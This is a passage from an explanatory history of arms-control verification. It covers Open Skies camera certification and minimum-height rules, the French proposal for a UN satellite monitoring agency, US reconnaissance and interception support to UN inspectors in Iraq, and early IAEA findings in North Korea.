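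The photographs were less sharp than the figure of 30 cm suggests. The treaty defines ground resolution as the smallest distance at which a viewer can tell two objects apart. To test this, the parties decided to measure the width of the narrowest black bar that a viewer could distinguish from its neighbour. Photo interpreters normally count both the bar and the equally wide gap beside it, so the treaty's 30 cm is 60 cm by the usual measure. Dunay and colleagues say that many participants were disappointed when they found out.

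By that usual measure, an interpreter needs about 60 cm to recognise a vehicle's general type, 30 cm to identify its model and 6 cm to describe its equipment. Open Skies cameras could therefore show only a vehicle's general type. Aircraft are larger, so about a metre is enough to identify the model, and the cameras were comfortably sharp enough for that.

### How the parties certified an aircraft

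Before a country could use an aircraft for observation flights, it had to invite all the other parties to examine the plane. The parties did this themselves because Open Skies had no equivalent of the test-ban treaty's secretariat, which uses its own experts to certify monitoring stations. They checked that the plane's cameras did not exceed the permitted image quality, whereas a seismic station has to meet a minimum standard.

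The country presenting the aircraft gives 60 days' notice. Up to 40 visitors can attend, at most four from any one country. Two weeks beforehand they receive photographs of each sensor, a description of its parts and instructions for operating it. When they arrive they also get the technical data for the lenses and film, and results from earlier test flights.

The ground examination can last three eight-hour periods. The hosts must open panels and compartments where necessary to expose the sensors. The visitors can take measurements and make sketches, and the hosts have no right to inspect their notes.

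The aircraft then flies over a calibration target, a pattern of black and white bars on the ground. The German target consists of painted aluminium sheets with 19 pairs of black bars. The widest bars measure 50 cm, and each pair is about 11% narrower than the one before, down to 6.25 cm. The plane makes at least five passes for each combination of camera, lens, film and filter. Ten inspectors from different countries examine the negatives through a magnifier, and each picks the narrowest pair they can still separate. The group discards the highest and lowest estimates and averages the other eight.

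The host and the visitors then write a report together. If they cannot agree on it, the aircraft may not make observation flights until they do. Any country that attends can therefore block a certification, while countries that do not attend have to accept the result. Certifying one aircraft can cover all others of the same model with identical sensors.

The parties had almost ten years to practise before the treaty entered into force. In June 1997 Germany invited 40 observers from 20 countries to examine its aircraft, and they approved all 24 combinations of sensor, film, filter and altitude that Germany tested. The aircraft crashed that September. At a rehearsal near Munich in 2001, results from a German and a French target differed by 20% because the bars on the two targets were spaced differently.

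The formal certifications took place between April and July 2002. They covered aircraft from Bulgaria, Hungary, Russia, Ukraine, Britain and the United States, as well as the camera pod that Norway and nine other countries shared.

### The minimum height

A camera records finer detail from lower down, so the parties cannot certify it as a 30 cm camera without also saying how high it has to fly. Their consultative commission, in which every party has a seat, adopted this formula in June 1992 for the minimum height of an optical camera:

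*H*min = (1/*n*) Σ [*H*ᵢ × (30/*L*ᵢ) × (0.4/*K*ᵢ)^0.45]

Here *n* is the number of photographs, at least five, and Σ means adding up the results for all of them. *H*ᵢ is the height of the aircraft in metres when it took photograph *i*, and *L*ᵢ is the width in centimetres of the narrowest bars that the inspectors could separate in it. *K*ᵢ is the contrast between the black and white areas. If white is *C* times as bright as black, then *K* = (*C* − 1)/(*C* + 1).

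If a camera resolves 30 cm bars from 1,500 metres at a contrast of exactly 0.4, both ratios in the formula are 1 and the minimum height is 1,500 metres. From 1,000 metres the same camera resolves bars of about 20 cm, because the smallest visible detail shrinks in proportion to the distance. The formula then gives 1,000 × 30/20, which is again 1,500 metres. A crew may not use the camera below that height, because its pictures would show more detail than the treaty allows.

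The last part of the formula corrects for targets with more contrast than the agreed 0.4, which make the camera look better than it would at that level. If white is three times as bright as black, the contrast *K* is 0.5. The factor (0.4/0.5)^0.45 is then about 0.90, which lowers the minimum height in the example to roughly 1,360 metres. The exponent of 0.45 came from laboratory tests on several lenses.

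The formula works well in clear weather, but haze also blurs photographs, and altitude measured by air pressure can be somewhat inaccurate. In practice, the parties tolerated any ground resolution between 25 and 35 cm.

The minimum heights for different cameras ranged from about 850 to 11,000 metres. A country with an excellent lens gets no finer detail than anyone else, because it has to fly higher. At that height it can photograph a wider strip of land, but cloud is more likely to get in the way. It can fly lower if it fits a filter that makes the picture worse.

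The rule is also easy to enforce. During the flight, the host's monitors can compare the plane's height with the minimum in the certification report, without examining the optics again. If bad weather forces the plane below that minimum, they can forbid the crew to use the camera.

### Why a weaker camera made sharing easier

A host country cannot choose who sees the photographs. Even if it trusts the country making the flight, it has to be comfortable with a hostile neighbour having them, because any party to the treaty can order copies. Because resolution is limited, the host knows in advance roughly how much that neighbour will learn. The photographs can show how many aircraft stand on a runway, for example, but not the details of their electronics.

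The country making the flight also has secrets to protect. If it used its best reconnaissance camera, every copy of the film would reveal what its intelligence services could see. Film from a commercial camera with a published resolution reveals very little about those capabilities and is unclassified.

The negotiations fit this explanation because NATO accepted limited sensors and sharing images with every member in the same 1991 offer. The limit was probably not the only reason sharing became acceptable, but without it the United States would probably not have put its most secret camera on a plane and sold the images to 25 governments.

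The trade-off was that Open Skies images provided less information, so a weapons analyst who needed to measure a missile's fins or identify a radar's components would still have to rely on a national satellite.

### Were the flights redundant?

When the treaty opened for signature in 1992, most analysts agreed that the United States would learn little from it that satellites had not already shown, according to the Congressional Research Service. Commercial satellites later made the same objection apply to everyone else. In 2004 the best of them showed details of about 60 cm. They have since reached 25 cm, slightly finer than the treaty limit, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation points out. Customers can buy these images without a quota, and the country photographed gets no notice.

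Dunay and colleagues defended the flights partly on technical grounds. Open Skies cameras photograph each place from two angles, which lets interpreters measure heights and identify objects more easily. They also argued that no satellite could match infrared images at 50 cm resolution. That was their best technical argument, but the parties benefited little from infrared imaging if they were still flying without infrared scanners in 2021.

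The political argument for Open Skies has lasted better. Former US secretary of state George Shultz said the treaty was the only way members without reconnaissance satellites could get "timely overhead imagery" to settle security concerns. The Congressional Research Service says the flights gave the parties more information about Russian forces near Ukraine.

Open Skies pictures are also harder to dismiss than intelligence photographs. Suppose Norway's film shows tanks at a Russian base where Russia says there are none. Russian personnel have searched the aircraft, watched the cameras and had the chance to observe the film being developed, and Russia has its own copy. Russia can offer an innocent explanation for the tanks, but it cannot easily call the film a forgery. Norway can also show the film to Hungary without revealing a secret source.

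Commercial satellite images do not have this chain of custody, but they have made it less valuable. Several companies may photograph the same base, and a government that disputed the images would have to explain why all the companies had faked the same tanks. Open Skies film also reaches fewer people, because only governments can obtain it, and they must use it for the treaty's purposes. No Open Skies body decides what a photograph shows, so each party interprets it independently.

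The flights were therefore useful to the United States mainly as a service to its allies. They offered small countries on Russia's border images that those countries could not get from their own satellites and might not want to buy from an American company.

### Kaliningrad, Georgia and the digital cameras

The first decade of Open Skies was fairly uneventful. The parties made their 500th flight in 2008, and in 2009 the United States flew 12 times over Russia and once over Ukraine. The main disputes were over Russia's restrictions on where foreign aircraft could fly.

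The Congressional Research Service (2019), citing the State Department, lists Russian restrictions on flights over Moscow, over Kaliningrad and along Russia's border with the Georgian regions of South Ossetia and Abkhazia. It also mentions a few occasions when Russia failed to give observation flights priority. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Open Skies Treaty* (2017) adds that Russia refused flights over Chechnya.

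Kaliningrad is a heavily armed part of Russia between Poland and Lithuania, separated from the rest of the country. Russia limited the length of flights over it, which made it harder for observers to photograph all of it. Moscow had some basis for this in the treaty, which lets a party set a separate flight distance for some detached territories. But the 1992 text listed no such limit for Kaliningrad, and flights of 5,000 km could start from Kubinka, only about 1,000 km away.

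The dispute over the Georgian border was about whether South Ossetia and Abkhazia are independent states. The treaty's ten-kilometre rule covers only borders with states that are not parties, and Georgia is a party. But Russia has recognised the two regions as independent since 2008, and on that view the rule applies to them. Accepting this would have brought the other parties close to accepting that the regions were no longer Georgian.

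The United States took the disputes to the consultative commission, which resolved some of them. The commission decides by consensus, so the other members could not outvote Russia on its own compliance. (Turkey used the same rule to keep Cyprus out of the treaty.) The United States responded to Russia's restrictions by shortening flights over Hawaii and stopping Russian missions from using two American air bases.

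Americans also argued about Russia's cameras. The parties' 2010 review conference had encouraged them to replace film with digital sensors, and in 2014 they certified a digital camera on a Russian An-30. Admiral Cecil Haney, who led US Strategic Command, warned that better optical technology would help Russia make up for weaknesses in its satellites. The United States nevertheless allowed a Russian plane with digital equipment to fly over its territory in June 2016.

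The dispute returned in September 2018, when Russia presented a newer aircraft, the Tu-214ON, for certification. The American delegation at first refused to sign the report. Because certification required consensus, one country's refusal was enough to ground the aircraft briefly. The delegation signed later that month.

Supporters of the digital cameras pointed out that they were commercially available, kept to the treaty's 30 cm resolution limit and recorded less detail than commercial satellites. These points rebut the charge that the cameras revealed forbidden detail, but they only partly address the concern about convenience. Computers can search and compare digital images more easily than film, and the treaty does not restrict how governments analyse the images.

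### Two withdrawals

The Trump administration announced on 22 May 2020 that the United States would leave the treaty, and the withdrawal took effect six months later. The administration cited concerns about Russian compliance, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Open Skies Treaty* (2021). Russia had restricted flights over small parts of its territory, but by leaving, the United States gave up access to all of it. American satellites could make up for most of the lost access, but allies had to decide whether the treaty was worth keeping without the United States.

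On 12 November 2020, Russian Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov said that the remaining parties would have to guarantee in writing that they would not close any of their territory to Russian flights, including areas with American bases, and that they would not give the United States data from flights over Russia.

According to Graef, Russia then stopped making flights and introduced quarantine rules that made foreign missions almost impossible. On 11 December it gave the consultative commission a draft decision, which the parties were due to discuss on 25 January. But on 22 December the Russian foreign ministry demanded that they accept it in legally binding form by 1 January. Sixteen European parties rejected the ultimatum on 30 December but were willing to keep talking in the commission.

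The treaty already gave Moscow part of what it wanted, because only parties have a right to the images, and they may use them only for the treaty's purposes. After the United States left, it no longer shared in the data, as the Congressional Research Service confirmed in April 2021. But the treaty provides no way to check what close American allies such as Germany and Poland do with their copies. President Putin said on 17 December that flights by NATO members would "make everything available to our US partners".

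A leak would have done Russia little military harm, because American satellites could already see more than an Open Skies camera. Russia had a better complaint about the loss of reciprocity, since American allies could still fly over Russia after the United States left, but Russian planes could no longer fly over the United States. Rammer (2021), in *Russia Officially Leaves Open Skies Treaty*, quotes Moscow as saying that the American departure had "seriously upset the balance of interests" among the parties.

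Russia announced on 15 January 2021 that it would begin its own withdrawal, but later said it could reverse the decision if the United States returned, according to *Russia May Leave Open Skies Treaty* (Reif and Bugos, 2021). This offer suggests that Russia cared more about flying over the United States than about what Germany might do with images from treaty flights.

Joe Biden had condemned the American withdrawal during his election campaign, so a return seemed possible, though it would probably have needed a two-thirds vote in the Senate. In March 2021 the State Department told allies that rejoining a treaty Russia was violating would send the "wrong message", and on 27 May the administration told Moscow that the United States would not return. Putin signed the withdrawal law on 7 June, and Russia's membership ended on 18 December.

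### A treaty without its main destination

The treaty is still in force. According to the OSCE's *Open Skies Consultative Commission*, it has 32 parties, and the commission meets monthly and reviews the flight quotas every year.

Those parties have much less reason to fly. Almost a third of all flights, and more than half of Canada's, had been over Russia and Belarus, and NATO members do not make observation flights over one another. Graef expected Western interest to move to Belarus and Ukraine, and possibly to Georgia and Bosnia. But Russia had dissolved its joint group with Belarus. Belarus had no observation aircraft of its own and decided neither to make nor to receive flights in 2022. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine that February closed Ukrainian airspace to civilian traffic.

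Aircraft were becoming scarce as well. At the end of 2021 only eight of the remaining parties had certified planes with sensors. Bulgaria had stopped flying its plane, Canada and France shared one camera pod, and Sweden had decided to stop leasing its aircraft to others. The parties had also failed to agree on quotas for 2022.

The Wilson Quarterly (2021) called Open Skies the last functioning pillar of Europe's system for controlling conventional forces. Others have proposed using the flights to watch the Arctic or help after disasters. Germany had bought a new Airbus A319 for Open Skies, and in July 2021 it used the plane outside the treaty to photograph floods in the west of the country.

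## The International Satellite Monitoring Agency that was never created

The Open Skies treaty, signed in 1992, gave countries without reconnaissance satellites a right to aerial photographs. France had proposed in 1978 that a United Nations agency give those countries satellite images. The International Satellite Monitoring Agency (ISMA) would have used such images, which only the United States and the Soviet Union then had, to check disarmament agreements and watch crises. The UN voted overwhelmingly to study the idea, but its members never set up the agency.

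### The French plan

President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing proposed the agency on 25 May 1978, at a special session of the UN General Assembly on disarmament. Western governments had once supported something similar. Dorn writes that at a 1958 conference on surprise attack, they suggested a disarmament organisation under the UN and a 115 kg satellite that could show details as small as five metres.

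In its memorandum, the French Government (1978) proposed two jobs for the agency. It would help monitor disarmament agreements, though it would need the consent of all parties to monitor those already in force. It would also investigate when a state believed another was breaking an agreement or threatening its security. George Ignatieff, who represented Canada on the Security Council during the Six-Day War of 1967, later said that with such an agency, the council would not have had to rely on the New York Times while Washington and Moscow had up-to-date information.

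The agency, however, would need a state's consent before investigating it. American and Soviet satellites photographed other countries without asking, and a government with something to hide would be the most likely to refuse. The Security Council could also start an investigation, but any of its five permanent members could veto it. By promising to respect the sovereign rights of states, France gave up much of the advantage that satellites have over inspectors.

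France wanted the agency to grow in three stages. The costs below are estimates that UN experts made later.

| Stage | What the agency would run | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A centre to analyse images from other countries' satellites | $8 million to set up and $25–30 million a year, plus any charge for the images |
| 2 | Ground stations receiving data directly from those satellites | $6–8 million per station, or $60–80 million for ten |
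| 3 | Its own satellites | About $1 billion for three |

### What the UN experts found

On 14 December 1978 the General Assembly voted 121 to 0 for a study of the proposal. Eighteen countries abstained, including the United States and the Soviet Union, and neither of those two had a member in the study group. Hubert Bortzmeyer of the French space agency chaired the group, whose other members came from countries such as Argentina, India, Sweden and Yugoslavia.

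In its preliminary findings, reported in the UN's *Monitoring of disarmament agreements and strengthening of international security* (1979), the group called for images at two ground resolutions. A resolution of three to five metres would reveal large weapon systems and military facilities. Describing most types of weapon would require about half a metre, which only a few national systems could achieve. Civilian satellites could not yet achieve either resolution, but the group expected them to approach three to five metres soon.

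Even the sharpest satellite images could supply only part of the evidence needed to verify the Partial Test Ban Treaty or the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They could not verify the 1971 ban on nuclear weapons on the seabed at all.

The group completed its 120-page final report, the UN's *Study on the implications of establishing an international satellite monitoring agency* (1981), in time for the next special session on disarmament. The experts found nothing in international law, including space law, to stop an international organisation from observing the Earth by satellite (Ushioda, 1992, *Satellite-Based Multilateral Arms Control Verification Schemes and International Law*, doctoral thesis, McGill University).

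Of the existing treaties, the seabed treaty's wording left the most room for the agency, because it explicitly allows verification through international procedures within the UN. But it was also among the treaties that satellites could do least to verify. The Antarctic Treaty reserves inspection for a group of its members, who would all have to agree to any change.

The experts suggested getting around such rules by letting a state use the agency as if it were the state's own national technical means. A country without satellites could then ask for images of a rival's territory, much as the United States could with its own satellites. But the agency's founding treaty would have to provide for this, and the rival would have to accept monitoring, either when it joined the agency or in a separate agreement.

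The experts seem to have preferred an organisation like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), with its own founding treaty and a formal link to the General Assembly. They saw a risk that the veto could hamper ISMA if it were a branch of the Security Council.

### Objections and replies

Thirty-eight governments sent the UN their views, which it published in *Vérification des accords de désarmement et renforcement de la sécurité internationale* (1979). Most supported the idea, though many had questions about cost, organisation and access to the images. Only Cuba and the United States opposed it, and the Soviet Union did not reply.

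Austria argued that the superpowers' monopoly on checking each other's nuclear weapons caused distrust elsewhere. (Dorn attributes this complaint to Australia, but the UN document shows it was Austria's.) Austria also thought an independent source of images might prevent a war if one superpower misread its own satellite images.

Admiral Stansfield Turner, who was director of the CIA when the US government opposed ISMA, wrote in 1985 that "we wanted exclusive control over the data" and that the American position had been a mistake. He thought the United States could safely share much of its older satellite technology, and he proposed an agency that would distribute images from American satellites. But his proposal would have let the United States withhold images to protect its methods, so other countries would still have seen only what it chose to release.

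Sharing images also raised fears about military secrets. Canada pointed out that observation satellites collected more than was needed to verify a treaty, and Spain worried that a member might use the images to threaten another country. The United States noted in its reply that any UN member could join the agency, including countries that had not signed the treaty it was monitoring. If all members could see everything, those countries would receive sensitive information about the treaty's parties. Some members would object to restricted access, which the agency probably could not enforce anyway.

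France answered that the agency could use its information only for its own tasks. In 1982, scientists at a Pugwash meeting in Versailles suggested giving the observed country an identical set of images. That country would then know what others had learned but could not stop them from using it.

The later Open Skies treaty suggests that governments could have tolerated some sharing. Its parties shared images almost as sharp as the half-metre resolution that the UN experts wanted. However, they agreed to this only after the Cold War, and they could inspect the aircraft and watch the cameras in use.

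The stronger American argument was that an international agency would have to interpret the images without the other intelligence available to American analysts. Washington also predicted that members would disagree over whether a country had broken its obligations. Requiring consensus would paralyse them, but few countries would accept a majority vote on a matter of national security. When the agency's findings differed from those of governments with their own satellites, the public might lose faith in verification altogether.

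Austria wanted experts who took no political instructions. Alva Myrdal, a Swedish disarmament expert, had gone further in 1974 and proposed that an international body investigate and the Security Council judge. The French memorandum covered only collecting, processing and distributing information, so the agency would not have had to vote on violations. The test-ban treaty later divided the work in a similar way between the data centre in Vienna and the member states. This division is harder to maintain with photographs, because an analyst who labels a shape "missile launcher" has already made much of the judgment.

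The US government said the agency might need as much money as the entire UN budget. The experts replied that even the third stage would cost well under 1% of the world's annual spending on arms. They estimated that a single manoeuvrable satellite for close-up pictures would cost $1.5 billion over ten years, or $150 million a year, including development and ground facilities. Dorn cites a figure of over $1.6 trillion for world military spending between 1978 and 1982. That is about $400 billion a year, so the satellite would have cost less than 0.04% of it. Governments could clearly have afforded the agency, but they would not necessarily have been willing to pay for it.

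The last major objection was that the agency had no specific treaty to verify. Engineers design satellites to look for specific things, and the United States pointed out that ISMA would have to choose its satellites before anyone knew what future treaties would limit. ISMA might have had to look for anything from missile silos to troop movements. Cuba wanted a separate method of verification for each disarmament measure. The Group of Scientific Experts also tested its design before a treaty existed, but its members knew they were looking for underground explosions.

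Starting with only an analysis centre would have postponed the choice of satellites, but the centre would have depended on images from the superpowers. The United States said it was unrealistic to expect governments to hand over raw data, which could reveal what their satellites could see and so help others to cheat. Spain concluded that the agency could work independently only in the third stage, when it had its own satellites, and that it would also need its own rockets and launch site. That stage was by far the most expensive, and the cheaper stages before it needed the superpowers' cooperation.

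### The Soviet change of mind

The special session of 1982 did not discuss the experts' report. That December, the General Assembly voted 126 to 9, with 11 abstentions, for a French proposal to have the secretary-general report on practical arrangements for the agency. The United States abstained again, but the Soviet Union and its allies now voted against. They objected that the agency would monitor countries without any link to actual disarmament and that its legal status was unclear. In October 1983 the secretary-general told the Assembly that it would have to choose a process and a legal framework for creating the agency, but the Assembly did not do so.

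Soviet policy changed under Gorbachev. The foreword to *Verification*, a study by two Soviet foreign ministry officials, Kokeyev and Androsov, calls the change after 1985 "dramatic". In 1985 Moscow proposed a World Space Organization, whose work would include monitoring a ban on weapons in space. In March 1988 it sent the Conference on Disarmament a plan for international verification of such a ban, *Establishment of an international system of verification of the non-deployment of weapons* (1988). Later that year it proposed an international monitoring and verification agency at the UN. Ushioda also lists a "resurrected ISMA" among the Soviet ideas of the period.

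The United States did not follow, and in 1986 it told the UN that it opposed replacing established forums with new machinery that might do harm. The two countries had largely swapped positions since the 1950s, when Washington promoted international inspection and Moscow complained of "control without disarmament". The Soviet proposals were part of a wider acceptance of verification, including on-site inspection, but they did not lead to an agency, which would have tested whether Moscow would share its best satellite images.

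Neither superpower could veto a General Assembly resolution, so their opposition does not fully explain why the agency was never created. Other countries could have started it without the superpowers, but most lacked satellites, and Japan had said that the agreement of the countries able to launch satellites was essential. France was developing satellites, but in 1982 it cut funding for Samro, its planned military reconnaissance satellite. In 1987 Dorn wrote that the proposal still had no sponsor.

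### What came instead

Canada avoided the problem of a general mandate by studying satellites for particular treaties. Its government hired Spar Aerospace to study two designs, both called PAXSAT. Spar completed the PAXSAT A study in February 1985. This satellite would approach others to find out whether they carried weapons. It would examine their antennas and openings and monitor their radio signals. Analysts would use its heat sensors to estimate how much fuel a satellite burned when it changed orbit. They could then work out the satellite's weight, because a heavier satellite gains less speed from the same amount of fuel. PAXSAT A would weigh under 4.5 tonnes, including about three tonnes of fuel for reaching its targets.

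The PAXSAT B study, completed in 1986, described a satellite system that would monitor armies in Europe every day. Spar calculated that a resolution of two metres would detect a tank four metres wide. A resolution of one metre would show whether a vehicle had tracks or wheels, and 25 cm would identify the tank. Both PAXSAT designs relied on technology available outside the superpowers, but neither got beyond the study stage. No treaty banned all weapons in space, and the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe relied on on-site inspections and national technical means.

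The Western European Union, a defence alliance, did create a satellite centre in 1992, and it became an EU agency in 2002, according to Europe Diplomatic Magazine. The centre, known as SatCen and based at Torrejón near Madrid, resembles the first stage of ISMA because it analyses images from satellites that others own. But its job is to support the EU's foreign and security policy, according to AI4Europe's *European Union Satellite Centre*, rather than to verify treaties for the whole UN. SatCen reports that in 2024 it delivered 18% of its output to Frontex, the EU's border agency. It gives European governments a shared source of analysis, but a country in Africa or Asia has no right to request its help against a neighbour.

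Commercial satellites did more to end the superpowers' monopoly. The best images now on sale are sharper than the half-metre resolution the UN experts wanted for close-up work. In *Verification Systems from Outer Space*, Hashimoto (1994) argued for reviving ISMA with civilian as well as military satellites, to help settle regional disputes. Instead, international bodies began to buy images for their existing work.

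In the early 1990s the IAEA looked at images supplied by the United States. It now buys its own from commercial companies, and of all the substitutes this comes closest to France's original aim. The IAEA's analysts know from nuclear safeguards agreements what to look for, and inspectors can often visit a site to check what an image seems to show. The agency also avoids the cost of building satellites and can compare images from several suppliers. It still depends on companies that may refuse to sell images and on governments that can restrict those companies.

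The IAEA's arrangement covers only nuclear activities. A government worried about tanks on its border can also buy satellite images of them, but there is no international agency like the proposed ISMA that it can ask to analyze them independently.

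## National intelligence lent to inspectors in Iraq and North Korea

Since nobody created the satellite agency that France had proposed, international inspectors in the early 1990s had to rely on national governments for pictures. The United States flew a U-2 reconnaissance plane over Iraq for United Nations weapons inspectors and gave the IAEA satellite photographs of a North Korean nuclear site. Iraq and North Korea both accused the inspectors of working for American intelligence, and Iraq's accusation was partly true.

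### A spy plane in UN colours

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and all missiles with a range over 150 km. The IAEA handled the nuclear programme, and a new UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) handled the rest. Inspectors could go anywhere in Iraq without notice, but they needed to know which sites to inspect. Tucker (1996), in *Monitoring and Verification in a Noncooperative Environment*, describes this problem from experience as an UNSCOM inspector. Iraq's declarations were incomplete and misleading, so UNSCOM sent copies to about 60 governments, and some replied with intelligence on sites that Iraq had left out.

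Satellite photographs were of limited use to UNSCOM because their resolution was secret. Governments let its chairman and chief inspectors see them, but its staff could not keep them to analyse. Photographs from the U-2 avoided this problem. The United States owned the plane, painted it in UN colours and flew it from Saudi Arabia at no charge. UNSCOM told the US government which places to photograph before each flight, and UNSCOM's analysts received the developed film afterwards and kept it. *Observations and Lessons Learned*, by UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC, reports that UNSCOM processed some film itself and had much of it processed commercially in Bahrain, but does not specify which film came from the U-2.

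The US government therefore knew which places interested the inspectors, and presumably saw the pictures too.

*Strategic Reconnaissance in the Near East* (Wilson, 1999) quotes UNSCOM's first chairman, the Swedish diplomat Rolf Ekéus, as calling the U-2 "indispensable". Ekéus said its photographs were much easier to release to inspectors from many countries, who built a library and compared pictures of the same site over time. By the end of October 1996, Iraq had counted 324 flights since August 1991, or a little over one a week. Ekéus wanted more, especially at night, because he knew the Iraqis were busy when the plane was away.

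Iraq sent the UN 114 letters about the flights and asked it to use Iraqi aircraft instead. That would have defeated the purpose, since an Iraqi crew would have known in advance which sites the inspectors suspected. But Iraq had reason to worry about the American U-2s. They can carry signal-interception equipment as well as cameras, and the United States was also using them over Iraq for its own military operations. Wilson, who had commanded a U-2 squadron in Saudi Arabia, reproduces a U-2 photograph of an Iraqi air-defence headquarters taken after an American cruise missile hit it in January 1993. Open Skies rules would have let Iraq search the aircraft and watch the cameras at work, but Iraq had no such check on U-2s flying from Saudi Arabia.

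### Eavesdropping through the inspections

The inspectors were open about the help they got from US intelligence agencies, but it was less clear what the agencies took in return. In 1992 Ekéus publicly praised the leads the agencies had supplied from satellites, U-2s and defectors, according to the Los Angeles Times (1992).

Iraq stopped inspections in August 1998, and the United States and Britain bombed it that December. On 6 January 1999 the Washington Post and the Boston Globe, relying on sources in the office of UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan, reported that the United States had used UNSCOM to learn about Saddam Hussein's security services. They also reported that this information had helped the United States choose targets for the bombing.

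Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* reports that the Clinton administration confirmed part of the story. At UNSCOM's request, the United States had installed equipment in Iraq to intercept the security services' coded radio messages. It gave intercepted material about banned weapons to UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, and his American deputy, and kept other material for itself.

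A more serious allegation followed on 2 March. Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* distinguishes it from the first. In 1996, American technicians had installed equipment to send pictures from UNSCOM's cameras to its Baghdad headquarters. According to the Washington Post, they had also hidden antennas in this equipment to listen to the Iraqi army.

| | Coded radio messages | Microwave links |
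|---|---|---|
| Whose messages? | Iraqi security services | Iraqi commanders and their units |
| Did UNSCOM know? | It asked for the equipment | Annan, Butler and Ekéus said they did not |
| What did UNSCOM receive? | The parts about banned weapons | Reportedly nothing |
| American response | Confirmed | No direct comment |

According to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*, White House spokesman David Leavy acknowledged that the United States had gathered intelligence but would not discuss whether UNSCOM had been told. He insisted that everything the United States did was to support UNSCOM. The claim about hidden antennas therefore rests on the Post's unnamed officials and documents, while Washington admitted intercepting the radio messages and keeping some of the results.

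American officials said the intelligence they had kept was a by-product of the search for weapons, and denied that UNSCOM had joined an effort to overthrow Saddam (Lippman and Goshko, 1999, *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied*). They blamed Iraq, because the same units guarded both the weapons and the president. This reasonably explains how the interception began, but it does not answer the complaint about the bombing, since a by-product can be just as useful for choosing targets as information collected for that purpose.

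The reports damaged UNSCOM's standing when the Security Council was deciding whether to keep it. Russia called for eliminating it. The reports do not explain why Iraq stopped the inspections, because Iraq had done so five months earlier.

### Would the inspectors have managed without help?

Tucker argues that inspectors need intelligence when the host country is hiding things, and gives an example from June 1991. American analysts had pictures of large saucer-shaped objects in Iraq but could not identify them until a human source explained that they were magnets for enriching uranium by a method most experts had nearly forgotten. The information helped the IAEA uncover a whole enrichment programme.

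Other discoveries depended more on the inspectors' own expertise. Iraq claimed that its Al Hakam factory made a bacterial pesticide. Inspectors noticed something no aerial photograph could have shown, which was that the factory's drying machine could produce particles too fine to settle on crops but the right size to be breathed deep into the lungs. Documents later confirmed that the factory was for biological weapons, and UNSCOM blew it up in 1996. By then UNSCOM's own information unit in New York was also choosing most of the sites for surprise inspections, using earlier inspection results and information from companies that had sold equipment to Iraq.

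Without national intelligence, the inspectors would probably have found much less in the first years, and less at undeclared sites. That is a reason to accept tips and photographs, but a much weaker reason to let the lending country run listening equipment inside the inspected country and decide which messages to pass on. Neither Russia nor China could check what the United States had left out, or tell whether a particular inspection served UNSCOM or the Pentagon. China and Pakistan had raised a similar objection to national evidence during the test-ban negotiations.

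### New rules for UNMOVIC

In March 1999 a panel appointed by the Security Council recommended that UNSCOM use UN employees as inspectors wherever possible. Fourteen of the panel's 20 members came from the inspecting agencies themselves, UNSCOM and the IAEA. That December the Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), under Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA.

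Governments had lent UNSCOM almost all of its headquarters staff and inspectors and paid their salaries. UNMOVIC hired nearly all of its people on UN contracts and trained them for several weeks, although it kept roughly a third of UNSCOM's experienced staff. It was funded by Iraqi oil sales, as UNSCOM had been since 1996, so it did not need donations from governments.

The rule on intelligence also changed. Governments could give UNMOVIC information but could expect none in return, according to Britain's Iraq Inquiry. The Institute for Science and International Security thought it would be a mistake for UNMOVIC to share nothing in return. When inspectors found equipment with both civilian and military uses, they had routinely asked the supplier's government about it. Asking such a question reveals some of what inspectors have found, so a strict one-way rule would have kept UNMOVIC from getting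 useful answers. Governments could also use what inspectors found to prosecute illegal exporters.

UNMOVIC could buy commercial satellite images instead of relying on those lent by governments, an option that did not exist when UNSCOM started. The sharpest images on the market showed details as small as ten metres in 1991 and one metre by 2000 (UNMOVIC's *Imagery, remote-sensing and geographic information systems* (2004)). The newer images were good enough to map a site before an inspection, and buying them let UNMOVIC choose what to photograph without telling a government.

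UNMOVIC still used the U-2. Iraq at first blocked the flights, saying it could not guarantee the plane's safety, but accepted them on 10 February 2003 (PBS NewsHour's *Iraq Approves Use of Surveillance Planes to Aid Inspectors* (2003)). The United States again owned and operated the planes, which flew at the inspectors' direction. UNMOVIC also had French Mirage aircraft, was testing German drones, and hoped to add a Russian Antonov (UN News' *UN inspectors carry out first U-2 surveillance flights in Iraq* (2003)). Borrowing from several governments with different policies on Iraq let UNMOVIC compare their pictures. But it still had to tell the U-2's American crews where to go, so information went both ways.

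In under four months UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites, many of them under pressure to follow leads from governments. Some of these leads concerned underground facilities and mobile laboratories. Blix told the Security Council that inspectors needed outside intelligence in a society as closed as Iraq's but had to analyse it critically. He said it had led them to documents in one case. UNMOVIC could hire its own staff and buy its own pictures, but it could not obtain defectors' accounts in the same way, and it could often test them only by visiting the site.

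### Two gloves that did not match

In North Korea, the IAEA's own measurements raised the first doubts. The country's safeguards agreement, which gave the agency the right to inspect its nuclear material, took effect in April 1992. North Korea declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, in 1990, from damaged fuel rods. It did this in a large building at Yongbyon that it called the Radiochemical Laboratory.

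Plutonium comes in several forms, called isotopes, and their proportions depend on how long the fuel has spent in a reactor. Plutonium and waste from the same batch of fuel should therefore match. Inspectors sampled both, and by July it was clear that the two did not match. The mismatch indicated that North Korea had plutonium it had not declared and that waste from the declared plutonium was missing. Blix, then director general, compared the plutonium and waste to two gloves from different pairs. The analysis suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium several times, but it could not show whether the undeclared plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

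According to an IAEA official interviewed in PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, North Korea did not know how much the samples could reveal when it let inspectors take them. The agency had only recently gained access to the technique through its work in Iraq.

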